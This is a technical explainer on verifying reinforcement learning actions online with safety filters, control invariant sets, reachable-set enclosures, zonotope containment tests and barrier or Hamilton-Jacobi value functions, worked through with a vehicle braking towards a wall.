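# Control invariant sets and forward reachability checks for verifying reinforcement learning actions online

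## What a safety check must prove before an action is taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of the system it controls, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation and then used them on real machines, making a humanoid robot squat and crawl and steering a small drone around moving obstacles.

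Trial and error is a problem when errors injure people or wreck equipment. An untrained agent explores more or less at random, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that it carries out undesirable actions many times while it learns. A trained policy has no safety guarantee either, because standard algorithms optimise task performance and do not ensure that the policy follows safety rules. One remedy is to check each action after the agent chooses it and execute only actions proven safe. The check must establish what an action will lead to before anyone has tried it, so it needs a mathematical model of the system.

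Let s be the current state, a the action and s′ the state at the next decision. The dynamics are a function g with s′ = g(s, a, w), where the disturbance w represents everything the model leaves out. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, include both gusts of wind and model errors in w, and for worst-case guarantees they assume that w lies in a known bounded set. This assumption doesn't require knowing which disturbance will occur or how likely it is. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible if disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

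The model represents safety rules as a constraint set X, which contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment it occurs. A check that only keeps the system in X from one moment to the next fails even in very simple cases.

### A vehicle in front of a wall

Take a vehicle that drives straight towards a wall. Its state consists of the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Every 0.5 s a controller picks an acceleration a between −4 and +2 m/s² and keeps it until the next decision. Once the vehicle has stopped, its brakes hold it. The only rule is that it must not touch the wall, so X contains all states with d > 0. With disturbances left out, one step of the dynamics is

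d′ = d − 0.5v − 0.125a,  v′ = v + 0.5a,

as long as the vehicle does not come to rest within the step.

At full braking the vehicle needs v²/8 metres to stop. Suppose it is 5 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s. It has broken no rule, but it needs 8 m to stop. Even under full braking, half a second later it is 1.5 m from the wall at 6 m/s, and it still has broken no rule. It hits the wall about 0.3 s after that, at almost 5 m/s.

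Looking one step ahead does not help if the check still only compares states with X. Even full acceleration from the same starting state leaves the vehicle 0.75 m from the wall at 9 m/s, a state still inside X, so this check would pass every available action. The mistake happened earlier, when an action took the vehicle into a state from which it could no longer stop in time.

Robot motion planners have long called such states inevitable collision states. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) describes the set of states from which a collision will eventually occur whatever the controller does. It gives the example of a vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h, a speed from which the vehicle above would need about 96 m to stop. The region grows with the square of the speed, and its shape can be very different from the obstacle's. If a small aeroplane cannot avoid a crash once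 it has flown into a cave, the region includes the whole cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in. *Inevitable collision states* extends the definition to moving obstacles, whose dynamics then matter as much as the robot's own.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives a similar example from everyday driving, in which a driver accelerates towards a green traffic light. Nothing is wrong at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may have too little distance left to stop. More generally, according to Schoellig and colleagues, safety requires a set of states from which the system can respect the constraints at all future times, and this set is usually smaller than X.

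### Where the system can go

A check therefore has to cover every state that an action could lead to. The reachable set at a given time contains all the states the system could be in at that time, given any admissible disturbance and any starting state consistent with the sensor readings. In the vehicle example, which has no uncertainty, the reachable set after one step is a single point. If the speed sensor may be wrong by 0.2 m/s in either direction, the set becomes a short line, and the distance to the wall after half a second is uncertain by 0.1 m each way. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) also defines the reachable set over a whole interval of time. A check on a drone needs this version, because the drone could clip the corner of a building between two decisions and be clear of it by the second.

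Exact reachable sets are rarely available. Althoff and colleagues explain that for many kinds of system, including some that only switch between constant velocities, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Simulation does not solve the problem, because it would need infinitely many runs, as *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes. A thousand simulated flights without a collision do not rule out a collision in the next one.

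Engineers compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually somewhat larger. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, no real trajectory can enter one. An overlap with unsafe states is inconclusive, because it may consist entirely of states the system can never reach.

### The safety function and its induction

Krasowski and colleagues express the test as a safety function φ, where φ(s, a) = 1 if the check has proved action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The actions that pass in state s form the set Aφ(s). A state is provably safe if at least one action passes in it, and Sφ is the set of these states. The vehicle at 5 m and 8 m/s is in X but not in Sφ.

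The central proposition is that a system which starts in Sφ can stay in X until the end of the episode, the period over which the agent acts, if it takes only certified actions. The proof is by induction. An action a is certified in state s if φ(s, a) = 1, which requires every state that a can lead to to lie in X and have a certified action of its own. The starting state has a certified action by the definition of Sφ. If the system takes that action, the next state lies in X and has a certified action whatever disturbance occurs, and the same reasoning applies at each later state. The last state of the episode must lie in X but needs no certified action, because no action follows it.

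The proof requires two conditions. First, the system must start in a provably safe state, because no check can keep a vehicle from crashing if it starts 5 m from a wall, moving toward it at 8 m/s. Second, each safe state must have a sequence of actions whose reachable states are all safe, which *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states as an explicit assumption.

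The definition of φ is recursive, since the verdict on one state depends on verdicts about the next. In a finite episode, one can in principle work backwards from the last step. A system that runs indefinitely has no last step, so the proof instead requires a control invariant set I, a subset of X in which every state has some action that keeps the system in I. The set is robust if the action does so under every admissible disturbance. Given such a set, induction shows that a system starting in I can be kept there at every later step.

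Krasowski and colleagues allow the safety function to reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Suppose that uncertainty about the brakes makes the check allow 9 m for stopping from 8 m/s when the real vehicle needs 8 m. The check will then keep the vehicle from reaching a point 8.5 m from the wall at that speed, although it could have stopped in time, and the journey will take a little longer. If the check instead allows only 7 m, it will let the vehicle reach a point 7.5 m from the wall at 8 m/s, where no action is safe any more. The induction then fails, and correct checks at later steps cannot restore it. The check therefore uses enclosures, which err on the large side. This caution restricts the agent's choice of actions. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) warns that overly cautious assumptions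 about disturbances can keep an agent from exploring and even from finishing its task.

### Hard, probabilistic and soft guarantees

Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it has a hard safety guarantee both during training and in later operation. Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning aim for something weaker, and readers can't tell from the word "safe" in a paper's title which kind of guarantee a method has.

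The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule. The agent can still try anything, so it learns about violations largely by committing them. The right penalty is also hard to choose. When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to squat without dropping too low, an ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method. But the right size for the penalty depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance. In their drone task, larger penalties made training unstable.

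A more principled approach treats safety as a separate constraint. The agent maximises its reward while the expected total of a safety cost does not exceed a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint and counts this among the most popular. Its weakness is that the limit applies only to the average. If each collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per episode, a policy that crashes once in every ten episodes satisfies the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit and states that it does not bound the cost of each run. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive limit on expected cost is the wrong objective where a violation is unacceptable.

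Probabilistic guarantees bound the chance of any safety violation during an episode. A limit on expected cost can provide such a bound if the cost is the number of steps spent in unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most this expected cost, so a tight enough limit on the cost also limits the probability. However, a low failure probability does not ensure a low expected cost. A policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays in the unsafe region for 50 steps, has a failure probability of 1% but an expected cost of 0.5. Probabilistic guarantees can also cover training. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the probability of avoiding unsafe states above a chosen level throughout learning, for systems with finitely many states and known safety dynamics. Krasowski and colleagues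 consider probabilistic methods mainly useful when errors and disturbances cannot be enclosed in a bounded set.

A hard guarantee requires every state that the system reaches to lie in X, under every admissible disturbance, from the first training step onwards. The guarantee is about the model, and it holds for the real system only if the model covers everything the real system can do. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists.

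### What happens to an action that fails

A safety filter runs the test and acts on the result. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that measures risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a mechanism that determines when to intervene. Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods by how they change the action. For example, suppose the check certifies accelerations from −4 to −1 m/s² in some state, and the vehicle's agent proposes +2 m/s².

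Action replacement substitutes a certified action for the proposed one, which it need not resemble. The substitute can be a random draw from Aφ(s) or the output of a failsafe controller, which in the example might brake at −4. If there is no time to compute Aφ(s), the failsafe controller is the only practical choice. Hadjiloizou and colleagues used replacement on a small quadrotor that flew through a narrowing artificial canyon in their laboratory, with a backup controller ready to take over. Their framework also allows substitutes that have only behaved well in practice, but a hard guarantee requires the substitute itself to be provably safe.

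Action projection replaces the proposed action with the nearest certified one, here −1. The filter minimises the distance between the proposed and executed actions, subject to φ = 1, and the induction ensures that a solution always exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses robust control invariant sets to describe the allowed actions in its experiments. Projection changes the proposed action as little as possible, but it needs a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "change lane" and "keep lane".

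Action masking restricts the agent's choice to Aφ(s) before it picks an action. If there are only a few possible actions, the filter tests each one, sets the probability of those that fail to zero and rescales the rest. If actions are continuous, it has to map the whole range onto the certified part. A linear map from [−4, +2] to [−4, −1] turns a proposal of +2 into −1, but it also turns −2 into −3, although −2 was already safe. Masking requires a usable set of certified actions in every state, whereas replacement needs only a check of one action and a fallback. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), which develops masks for continuous actions, acknowledges that obtaining this set can be a major challenge when it differs from state to state, as it usually does for safety.

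All of these interventions require a way to compute φ, and Krasowski and colleagues outline two. A designer can compute a control invariant set I beforehand, so that the check during operation only has to confirm that all states reachable in the next step lie in I. Alternatively, the check can predict the states reachable over a finite horizon, under the proposed action and a sequence of actions after it, and confirm that they all lie in X. Unless the episode ends at that horizon, the check must also confirm that the last of these states lie in a terminal set T, where a known controller keeps the system safe forever.

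## Checking one step against a control invariant set computed beforehand

Almost all the computation for a filter that uses a control invariant set I happens before the first action. A designer derives I from the model, the constraint set X and the disturbance bounds, and the filter then only has to predict a single step.

Let R(s, a) be the set of next states g(s, a, w) over all admissible disturbances w. I is robust control invariant if every s in I has an action a with R(s, a) ⊆ I. One action must work for all admissible disturbances because the controller chooses it before the disturbance occurs. The safety function is φ(s, a) = 1 if R(s, a) ⊆ I, and 0 otherwise.

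### Why one step is enough

Suppose the system is in a state s in I at step k. By robust invariance, at least one action a satisfies R(s, a) ⊆ I, so the filter can certify it. Whichever certified action the filter executes, the next state is in R(s, a) and therefore in I. By induction, a system that starts in I stays there, and the filter can certify an action at every step. Since I lies inside X, the system never violates a constraint.

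The method's main attraction is that a prediction over one step gives a guarantee over infinitely many steps. The proof does not depend on the policy, so an engineer can retrain the agent, or let it update its policy after every step, without changing the set or the proof.

The test is also as permissive as any correct test if I is the maximal robust control invariant set. When an action fails, some disturbance leads to a state outside I, from which no controller can guarantee that the constraints will be satisfied, so every correct test must reject that action too.

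In practice, the filter usually tests an enclosure of R(s, a). Every available action's enclosure may extend outside I even when one of the actions is safe, so the filter needs a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues use the provably safe controller that the offline computation produces along with the set.

### The vehicle's set

For the vehicle in front of the wall, let d now be the distance to a line just before the wall, so that stopping at d = 0 is safe. Take I = {d ≥ v²/8}, the set of states from which full braking stops the vehicle by that line. Full braking at −4 m/s² for half a second changes the state to d′ = d − 0.5v + 0.5 and v′ = v − 2. Then d′ − v′²/8 = d − v²/8, so the margin is unchanged and the vehicle remains in I. Below 2 m/s, the vehicle stops within the step after travelling v²/8 metres, which is at most d, so it also remains in I. The set is therefore control invariant.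 It is also maximal, because from any state outside it, even full braking cannot stop the vehicle before it crosses the line.

Suppose the vehicle is 10 m away at 8 m/s. It needs 8 m to stop, so it is in I with 2 m to spare. Coasting for one step would leave it 6 m away at 8 m/s, where it would still need 8 m to stop, so the filter rejects this action. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave it 6.25 m away at 7 m/s, where it would need 6.125 m, so the filter accepts this action. For a general action a, the condition d′ ≥ v′²/8 becomes a² + 36a + 64 ≤ 0. Within the vehicle's limits, this holds for a from −4 to about −1.88 m/s².

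The set shrinks if a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, one eighth of the braking limit, adds to the acceleration. Full braking then achieves only 3.5 m/s² in the worst case, so the robust set is d ≥ v²/7. The vehicle needs 9.14 m, so it is still inside. Braking at 2 m/s² no longer passes, because in the worst case it leaves 6.19 m at 7.25 m/s, and the vehicle needs 7.51 m at that speed. The safe actions now range only from −4 to about −3.18 m/s², which is less than half of the range without the disturbance.

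The induction covers only the moments when the controller decides. This is enough here because the vehicle never reverses, so it is closest to the wall at the end of each step. A drone could leave X and return between two decisions, so its filter must also check that the reachable set over the whole interval stays in X.

### A test for containment

The vehicle's condition came from a formula specific to this example. A general filter needs a test that works for any set of a given shape. Krasowski and colleagues describe the invariant set by linear inequalities, I = {s : Hs ≤ q}, where each row of H and entry of q define one flat face. They represent the reachable set as a zonotope, which consists of all points c + Gλ whose coefficients λ lie between −1 and 1. The columns of G are its generators. The zonotope lies in I exactly when

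Hc + |HG|**1** ≤ q,

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry and **1** is a column of ones.

The inequality can be derived one face at a time. Let h be a row of H. Over the zonotope, h·s equals h·c plus a sum of terms λᵢ(h·gᵢ), one for each generator gᵢ. Each λᵢ can be chosen separately from [−1, 1], so the sum is largest when every λᵢ is +1 or −1, matching the sign of h·gᵢ. The maximum is therefore h·c + Σ|h·gᵢ|, and the whole zonotope satisfies the face's constraint if and only if this does not exceed the corresponding entry of q. The check takes a few matrix multiplications.

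For the vehicle, the test replaces the curved set d ≥ v²/7 with a polygon inside it. Straight lines join neighbouring points on the curve at 0, 1.75, 3.5, 5.25, 7 and 8.75 m/s, and the polygon excludes speeds above 8.75 m/s. The 1.75 m/s spacing is the speed that full braking removes in one step under the worst disturbance. Such a step moves each corner to the next lower one and each edge onto the next edge, until the vehicle stops, so the polygon is also robust control invariant.

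From 10 m and 8 m/s, an action a gives a reachable set with centre c = (6 − 0.125a, 8 + 0.5a). The disturbance contributes a single generator, (−0.0625, 0.25), so the set is a short line. The edge between 5.25 and 7 m/s has the inequality −d + 1.75v ≤ 5.25. Its left side at the centre is 8 + a, and the generator adds 0.5. Braking at 4 m/s² gives 4.5 and passes, while braking at 3 m/s² gives 5.5 and fails. The same calculation for every edge gives a limit on the action:

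| Edge of the polygon | Largest value of the left side after action a | Actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| −d + 0.25v ≤ 0 | −3.875 + 0.25a | a ≤ 15.5 |
| −d + 0.75v ≤ 0.875 | 0.25 + 0.5a | a ≤ 1.25 |
| −d + 1.25v ≤ 2.625 | 4.375 + 0.75a | a ≤ −2.33 |
| −d + 1.75v ≤ 5.25 | 8.5 + a | a ≤ −3.25 |
| −d + 2.25v ≤ 8.75 | 12.625 + 1.25a | a ≤ −3.10 |
| v ≤ 8.75 | 8.25 + 0.5a | a ≤ 1 |

An action must pass every row, so the safe actions run from −4 to −3.25 m/s². The curved set allowed actions up to about −3.18 m/s², and the small difference comes from using straight edges.

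### From the test to the safe actions

The last column shows that the inequality does more than accept or reject one proposal. If the dynamics are linear, s′ = As + Ba + w, and the disturbance set is a zonotope centred on zero with generators G, then the centre of the reachable set is As + Ba and its generators do not depend on the action. The test becomes

HBa ≤ q − HAs − |HG|**1**.

Once the filter has measured s, every term on the right-hand side is a known number, and the conditions are linear inequalities in a. Together with the actuator limits, these inequalities define the complete set of certified actions. A filter that masks actions can use this set directly.

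A projecting filter chooses the action ã that minimises ‖ã − a‖² while satisfying the same inequalities. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and to the global optimum. For the vehicle, the filter changes a proposed +2 m/s² to −3.25 m/s². In theory a solution always exists, but Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors sometimes left the problem without one, so a projecting filter needs a fallback too. If the dynamics are nonlinear, linearisation errors enlarge the reachable set by an amount that can depend on the action, and the inequalities are no longer exactly linear.

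### Sets with too many faces

The test requires the faces of I, but methods that scale to many state variables often produce I as a zonotope, and computing a zonotope's faces from its generators soon becomes impractical. In n dimensions, each face is parallel to n − 1 of the generators, and nearly every choice of n − 1 generators produces a pair of opposite faces. A zonotope with m generators can therefore have 2·C(m, n − 1) faces, where C(m, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 generators from m. Three generators in the plane give a hexagon, and fifty generators in ten dimensions can give about five billion faces. Krasowski and colleagues call the conversion too computationally demanding for higher-dimensional systems and leave generator-based versions of their methods to future work.

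The alternative is to leave I as a zonotope and test whether one zonotope lies in another. Kulmburg and Althoff proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that this problem is co-NP-complete. A zonotope lies in a convex set if all its corners do, but checking the corners of a zonotope with m generators can require trying up to 2^m combinations of signs. Each face of the outer set determines which signs are worst, but if the faces aren't known, there is no short list of directions to try. The problem is in co-NP because one corner outside the outer set is enough to confirm easily that containment fails. It is also as hard as any other problem in co-NP, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

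This is less of a problem for online checking than it sounds, because Kulmburg and Althoff also give exact algorithms that run in polynomial time if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed. The reachable set one step after a measured state may have only a few generators. The vehicle's reachable set has one generator and therefore two corners.

For larger reachable sets there is a quick test that errs on the safe side. Let the reachable set have centre c and generators G, and let I have centre c_I and generators G_I. The test looks for a matrix Γ and a vector ω with

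G = G_I Γ and c_I − c = G_I ω,

such that the absolute values in each row of Γ and ω together sum to at most 1. If they exist, any reachable point c + Gλ equals c_I + G_I(Γλ − ω), and the coefficients Γλ − ω all lie between −1 and 1. The point is therefore in I. Finding Γ and ω is a linear program, and the conditions also fit into a projection problem, which is how *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* applies them.

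If no such Γ and ω exist, the result is inconclusive. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, bounded the possible error. Let r be the smallest row-sum limit for which the linear program has a solution. Containment holds if r is at most 1 and fails if r exceeds √m, where m is the number of generators of the inner set plus one for the offset between the centres. They describe the test as surprisingly accurate in practice, and prove it exact when the outer set is a parallelotope (a slanted box). But a parallelotope in n dimensions has only 2n faces, so containment in it would be easy to check with inequalities anyway.

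*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) improves the worst-case error to a factor proportional to √(n/log n), which depends on the dimension and not on the number of generators. Because its algorithm samples random directions, it has a small, adjustable probability of wrongly reporting containment. The older linear program is more suitable when a hard guarantee is needed, because it proves containment whenever it reports it.

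### Barrier functions and value functions

Other researchers start from a function instead of a set. A control barrier function b assigns a number to each state so that {s : b(s) ≥ 0} lies in X and can serve as I. Schoellig and colleagues give the discrete-time condition on an action as

b(s′) − b(s) ≥ −α(b(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If b(s) is not negative, the condition gives b(s′) ≥ b(s) − α(b(s)) ≥ 0, so the next state is in the set again. A valid barrier function must have an action that satisfies the condition in every state of the set, and with disturbances the action must satisfy it for every admissible w. This is a one-step containment test with an additional limit on how quickly the margin may shrink.

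Let α(r) = κr with κ between 0 and 1. Then b(s′) must be at least (1 − κ)b(s), and κ = 1 gives the plain set check. For the vehicle without disturbance, b(s) = d − v²/8 is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. This is 2 m when d = 10 m and v = 8 m/s. With κ = 1, the vehicle may use all of this distance in one step, so braking at 1.88 m/s² or more passes. With κ = 0.5, it must keep 1 m, which requires braking at 2.90 m/s² or more. As κ approaches 0, only full braking passes.

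This additional limit addresses a weakness of plain set checks. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, observe that such checks typically do nothing until the system is about to leave the set, then intervene abruptly. The checks also provide no way to return a system that has been pushed out. For linear systems, the researchers turn any convex control invariant set I with the origin in its interior into a barrier function. The function equals 1 minus the factor by which I must be scaled for its edge to pass through s, so it is 1 at the origin, 0 on the edge of I and negative outside. If a suitable larger robust invariant set surrounds I, the same filter steers the system back to I from the surrounding region.

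Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, also produces such a function. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define a value function V. For safety, V(s) is the closest the system will ever come to the unsafe region if the controller does its best to stay away from it under the worst possible disturbance. If V(s) is negative, the disturbance can force a violation. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set, and a filter can test whether V remains nonnegative at every possible next state. For the undisturbed vehicle, the best control is full braking and the closest approach is where it stops, so V(s) = d − v²/8, which is the same expression as the barrier function and the formula for I.

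Borquez and colleagues prove that a differentiable value function acts as a robust barrier function for any rate of approach the designer chooses. An engineer can therefore adjust the filter during operation without recomputing V. Their proofs are for continuous time, but real controllers act in steps. In a simulated rocket landing, the filter had to keep the rocket able to reach its pad. With most versions of the filter, the rocket ended slightly outside the pad because the correction came one time step late. Testing the next state instead of the current one avoids this delay, provided the set is invariant for a controller that holds each action for a full step.

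Reinforcement learning work has used precomputed sets of both kinds. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues (2020) define the safe states as a robust control invariant set and check actions with a worst-case linear model of the dynamics. Fisac and colleagues (2019) compute the safe set by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, let the agent act freely inside it, and switch to an optimal safety controller at the border. They argue that in uncertain real environments, moving as far as possible from danger is better than projecting onto the nearest safe action. A projected action often leaves the system at the edge of the set, where a slightly larger disturbance than expected would push it out.

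### What the set was computed for

A precomputed set is valid only for the model and constraints used to compute it, which seriously limits this check. Suppose a wet road reduces the vehicle's braking from 4 to 3 m/s². The filter still accepts a state 8 m from the wall at 8 m/s, although the vehicle now needs 10.7 m to stop and will hit the wall at 4 m/s even under full braking. Every step up to that point passes the check, so it gives no warning. Moving obstacles cause a similar problem because they change the constraints faster than most sets can be recomputed.

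A designer can prepare for foreseeable changes by including them in w. Allowing for braking as weak as 3 m/s² gives the set d ≥ v²/6, which lowers the permitted speed at 10 m from the wall from 8.9 to 7.7 m/s on every road, wet or dry. Changes larger than those included in w require a new set.

In return, the check is fast and its running time is known in advance. Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch tested their filter on an electric motor whose controller acts every 150 microseconds. They computed the maximal control invariant set for the two motor currents and solved the projection problem offline for every possible input. The solution divides the inputs into 127 regions, each with one simple formula. Online, the filter only finds the region containing the current input and evaluates its formula, which takes at most 28.04 microseconds.

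The check takes longer for larger systems. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the same group represented the set as a zonotope with 50 generators and solved a quadratic program at each step, which took 3.4 milliseconds on average. That is too slow for the motor but fast enough for the pendulums, whose controller acts every 0.1 seconds.

The objection matters little for the motor. Its current limits are fixed, and its model did not change during the test because the motor ran at a constant 1,000 revolutions per minute. For a machine like this, the offline computation can take as long as necessary, and engineers can inspect the result before they switch the machine on. A robot among people has neither fixed constraints nor a fixed model of its surroundings, so a set computed in advance covers only part of the problem.

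## How control invariant sets are computed and for how large a system

A control invariant set can be computed offline with no deadline, but for many systems the computation would need more memory than any computer has. How large a system a method can handle depends mostly on how it represents the set. Grids can represent sets of any shape, but they work only for systems with a few state variables. Simpler shapes work for 20 or more variables but leave out many safe states.

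### Removing states until nothing changes

The classical method starts from the constraint set X and removes states in rounds. Let K₀ = X. Each round keeps a state only if some action takes the system into the current set under every admissible disturbance:

Kₖ₊₁ = {s in Kₖ : R(s, a) ⊆ Kₖ for some action a}.

If a round removes nothing, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the set, so the set is robust control invariant. It is also maximal, because no round can remove a state in the maximal set. Each such state has an action that leads back into that set, which lies inside every Kₖ.

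Dimitri Bertsekas published this recursion in 1972, and Franco Blanchini surveyed the field in *Set invariance in control* (1999). Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, also deals with the states from which a system can stay within given limits forever. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (Decardi-Nelson and Liu, 2020) gives "discriminating kernel" as another name for the maximal robust control invariant set.

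For the earlier example of an undisturbed vehicle in front of a wall, with a top speed of 8 m/s, full braking is always the best action for staying in the set. In k steps of full braking from a speed v of at least 2k, the vehicle covers kv/2 − k²/2 metres, so at these speeds Kₖ contains the states with at least that distance to the wall. At 8 m/s, the required distance rises from 0 to 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8 m over four rounds. The fifth round removes nothing, so the result is the set d ≥ v²/8 from the previous section.

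If the computation stops after one round, K₁ still contains the state 5 m from the wall at 8 m/s, from which a crash is certain. A filter that used K₁ would let the vehicle enter this state and would then find no action to certify, because even full braking leaves the vehicle 1.5 m from the wall at 6 m/s, and the states in K₁ at that speed are at least 2.5 m away. In general, Kₖ contains the states from which the system can respect the constraints for k steps, including those from which it must fail at step k + 1. Kₖ is therefore an outer approximation of the maximal set, and membership guarantees only that the system can stay safe through step k.

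Gruber and Althoff report in *Computing Safe Sets of Linear Sampled-Data Systems* that the procedure does not finish in most cases, so stopping early matters more. Without a speed limit, even the vehicle's iteration runs forever, because each round still removes states at higher speeds.

Working outwards avoids this problem. The engineer must start from a small set already known to be invariant, then add states from which some action leads into it under every disturbance. Every intermediate set is also invariant, so the engineer can stop at any time and keep the guarantee, though stopping early leaves out some safe states. For the vehicle, the obvious starting point is standstill, and successive rounds add the safe states with speeds up to 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s.

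### A value at every grid point

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability runs the classical iteration with numbers instead of yes-or-no decisions. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from s to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. In discrete time, the value function V from the previous section is the limit of

V₀(s) = ℓ(s),  Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of min over w of Vₖ(g(s, a, w))}.

The inner minimum gives the worst disturbance for a given action, and the outer maximum selects the action whose worst case is least bad. Vₖ(s) is therefore the closest approach to danger over k steps, and the states with Vₖ(s) ≥ 0 form Kₖ. For the vehicle at 5 m and 8 m/s, the values are 5, 1.5, −1, −2.5 and −3, and they stay at −3 because the vehicle is 3 m short of the room it needs. In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

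A computer stores V at the points of a grid over the state space and interpolates between them. The method can handle nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape, including sets with holes, although interpolation makes the result approximate. The drawback is the size of the grid. *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, by Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff, describes the complexity as exponential in the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable and 8 bytes per value, four variables need 0.8 gigabytes, five need 80 gigabytes and six need 8 terabytes. With 30 points per variable, six variables need about 6 gigabytes and seven need about 175 gigabytes.

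The dimension limit therefore depends on the grid's resolution. A laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, like the one Schäfer and colleagues used, can store the fine grid for four variables and the coarse grid for six. A hundred times more memory would add only one variable to the fine grid. A drone model with position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates has twelve variables, and even the coarse grid would take about four million terabytes.

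Some researchers avoid the grid by replacing the equation with polynomial inequalities that an optimiser can solve. According to Schäfer and colleagues, these methods generally require a controller designed in advance. They also describe a related approach that handled six state variables, but it computes outer approximations of the maximal control invariant set. Control barrier functions are also difficult to find, because someone has to guess the function, construct it from many trajectories or solve an optimisation problem that grows quickly with the size of the system.

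### Graphs of cells

Decardi-Nelson and Liu turn the search for the maximal set into a graph problem. They divide X into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another if some action can take the system from a state in the first to a state in the second. If every path from a cell soon leaves X, the cell cannot belong to the maximal set, so the algorithm deletes it. The algorithm then halves the remaining cells and repeats, so it uses small cells only in the region it has not ruled out.

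The surviving cells again form an outer approximation, because a cell survives if even one of its paths never ends. To get an inner approximation, Decardi-Nelson and Liu enlarge every predicted next state by a small margin ε and stop when a round shrinks the set by no more than ε. The margin is meant to cover the states that further rounds would have removed.

The algorithm handles disturbances less strictly than the paper's definition of robust invariance requires. It builds a separate graph for each disturbance and keeps the cells that remain in all of them. The action can therefore differ from one disturbance to the next, as if the controller knew the disturbance in advance. For example, take the system s′ = s + a + w, where a and w each lie between −1 and 1 and X is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. For each w, the action a = −w keeps the state where it is, so the algorithm keeps every cell.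 A real controller has to choose a before it knows w, and the possible next states then span an interval of length 2. X has length 0.2, so no state in it is safe.

Both of their examples have two state variables. They halved the cells up to 16 times, which gives at most 65,536 cells, or 256 along each axis. The same resolution in four dimensions would take up to 4.3 billion cells. They also predicted where each cell leads from a few sample points and five sample actions, which can miss some of the states the system could reach. They mention interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed upper and lower bounds, as an alternative.

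Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, use such bounds throughout. Their algorithm divides the region into boxes and encloses the states reachable from each one. It discards a box if the enclosure lies entirely outside the current set, and keeps it if a single action takes the whole box into the set. It halves any other box until the pieces reach a minimum width, then leaves out those still undecided, so any error makes the computed set too small rather than too large. The algorithm also finds continuous ranges of suitable actions without sampling them. The basic version assumes no disturbance, but Brown and colleagues allow for bounded noise by requiring next states to land some distance inside the set. The number of boxes still grows quickly with the dimension.

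### Growing a zonotope

Gruber (2024) writes in *Scalable Robust Controller Synthesis for Computing Safe Sets* that existing methods typically require exponential computation or are excessively conservative. Schäfer and colleagues avoid the exponential computation by looking for a large invariant zonotope instead of the maximal invariant set. A box in 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 corners, but it can be represented as a zonotope with only a centre and 20 generators.

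Their conditions for a valid set account for the system's motion between two readings of a digital controller. All states reachable at the next reading must lie in I, but the states in between need only lie in X. Requiring the system to stay in I at every instant would make the set unnecessarily small. The controller's actions must also respect the actuator limits.

The algorithm computes the set and its controller together. The set surrounds a steady state, such as a pole balanced upright on a cart. Each state in the set has the form c + Gλ, where c is the set's center, the columns of G are its generators, and the coefficients λ lie between −1 and 1. The controller assigns an action to each generator and combines these actions with the same coefficients, which gives an action for every state in the set.

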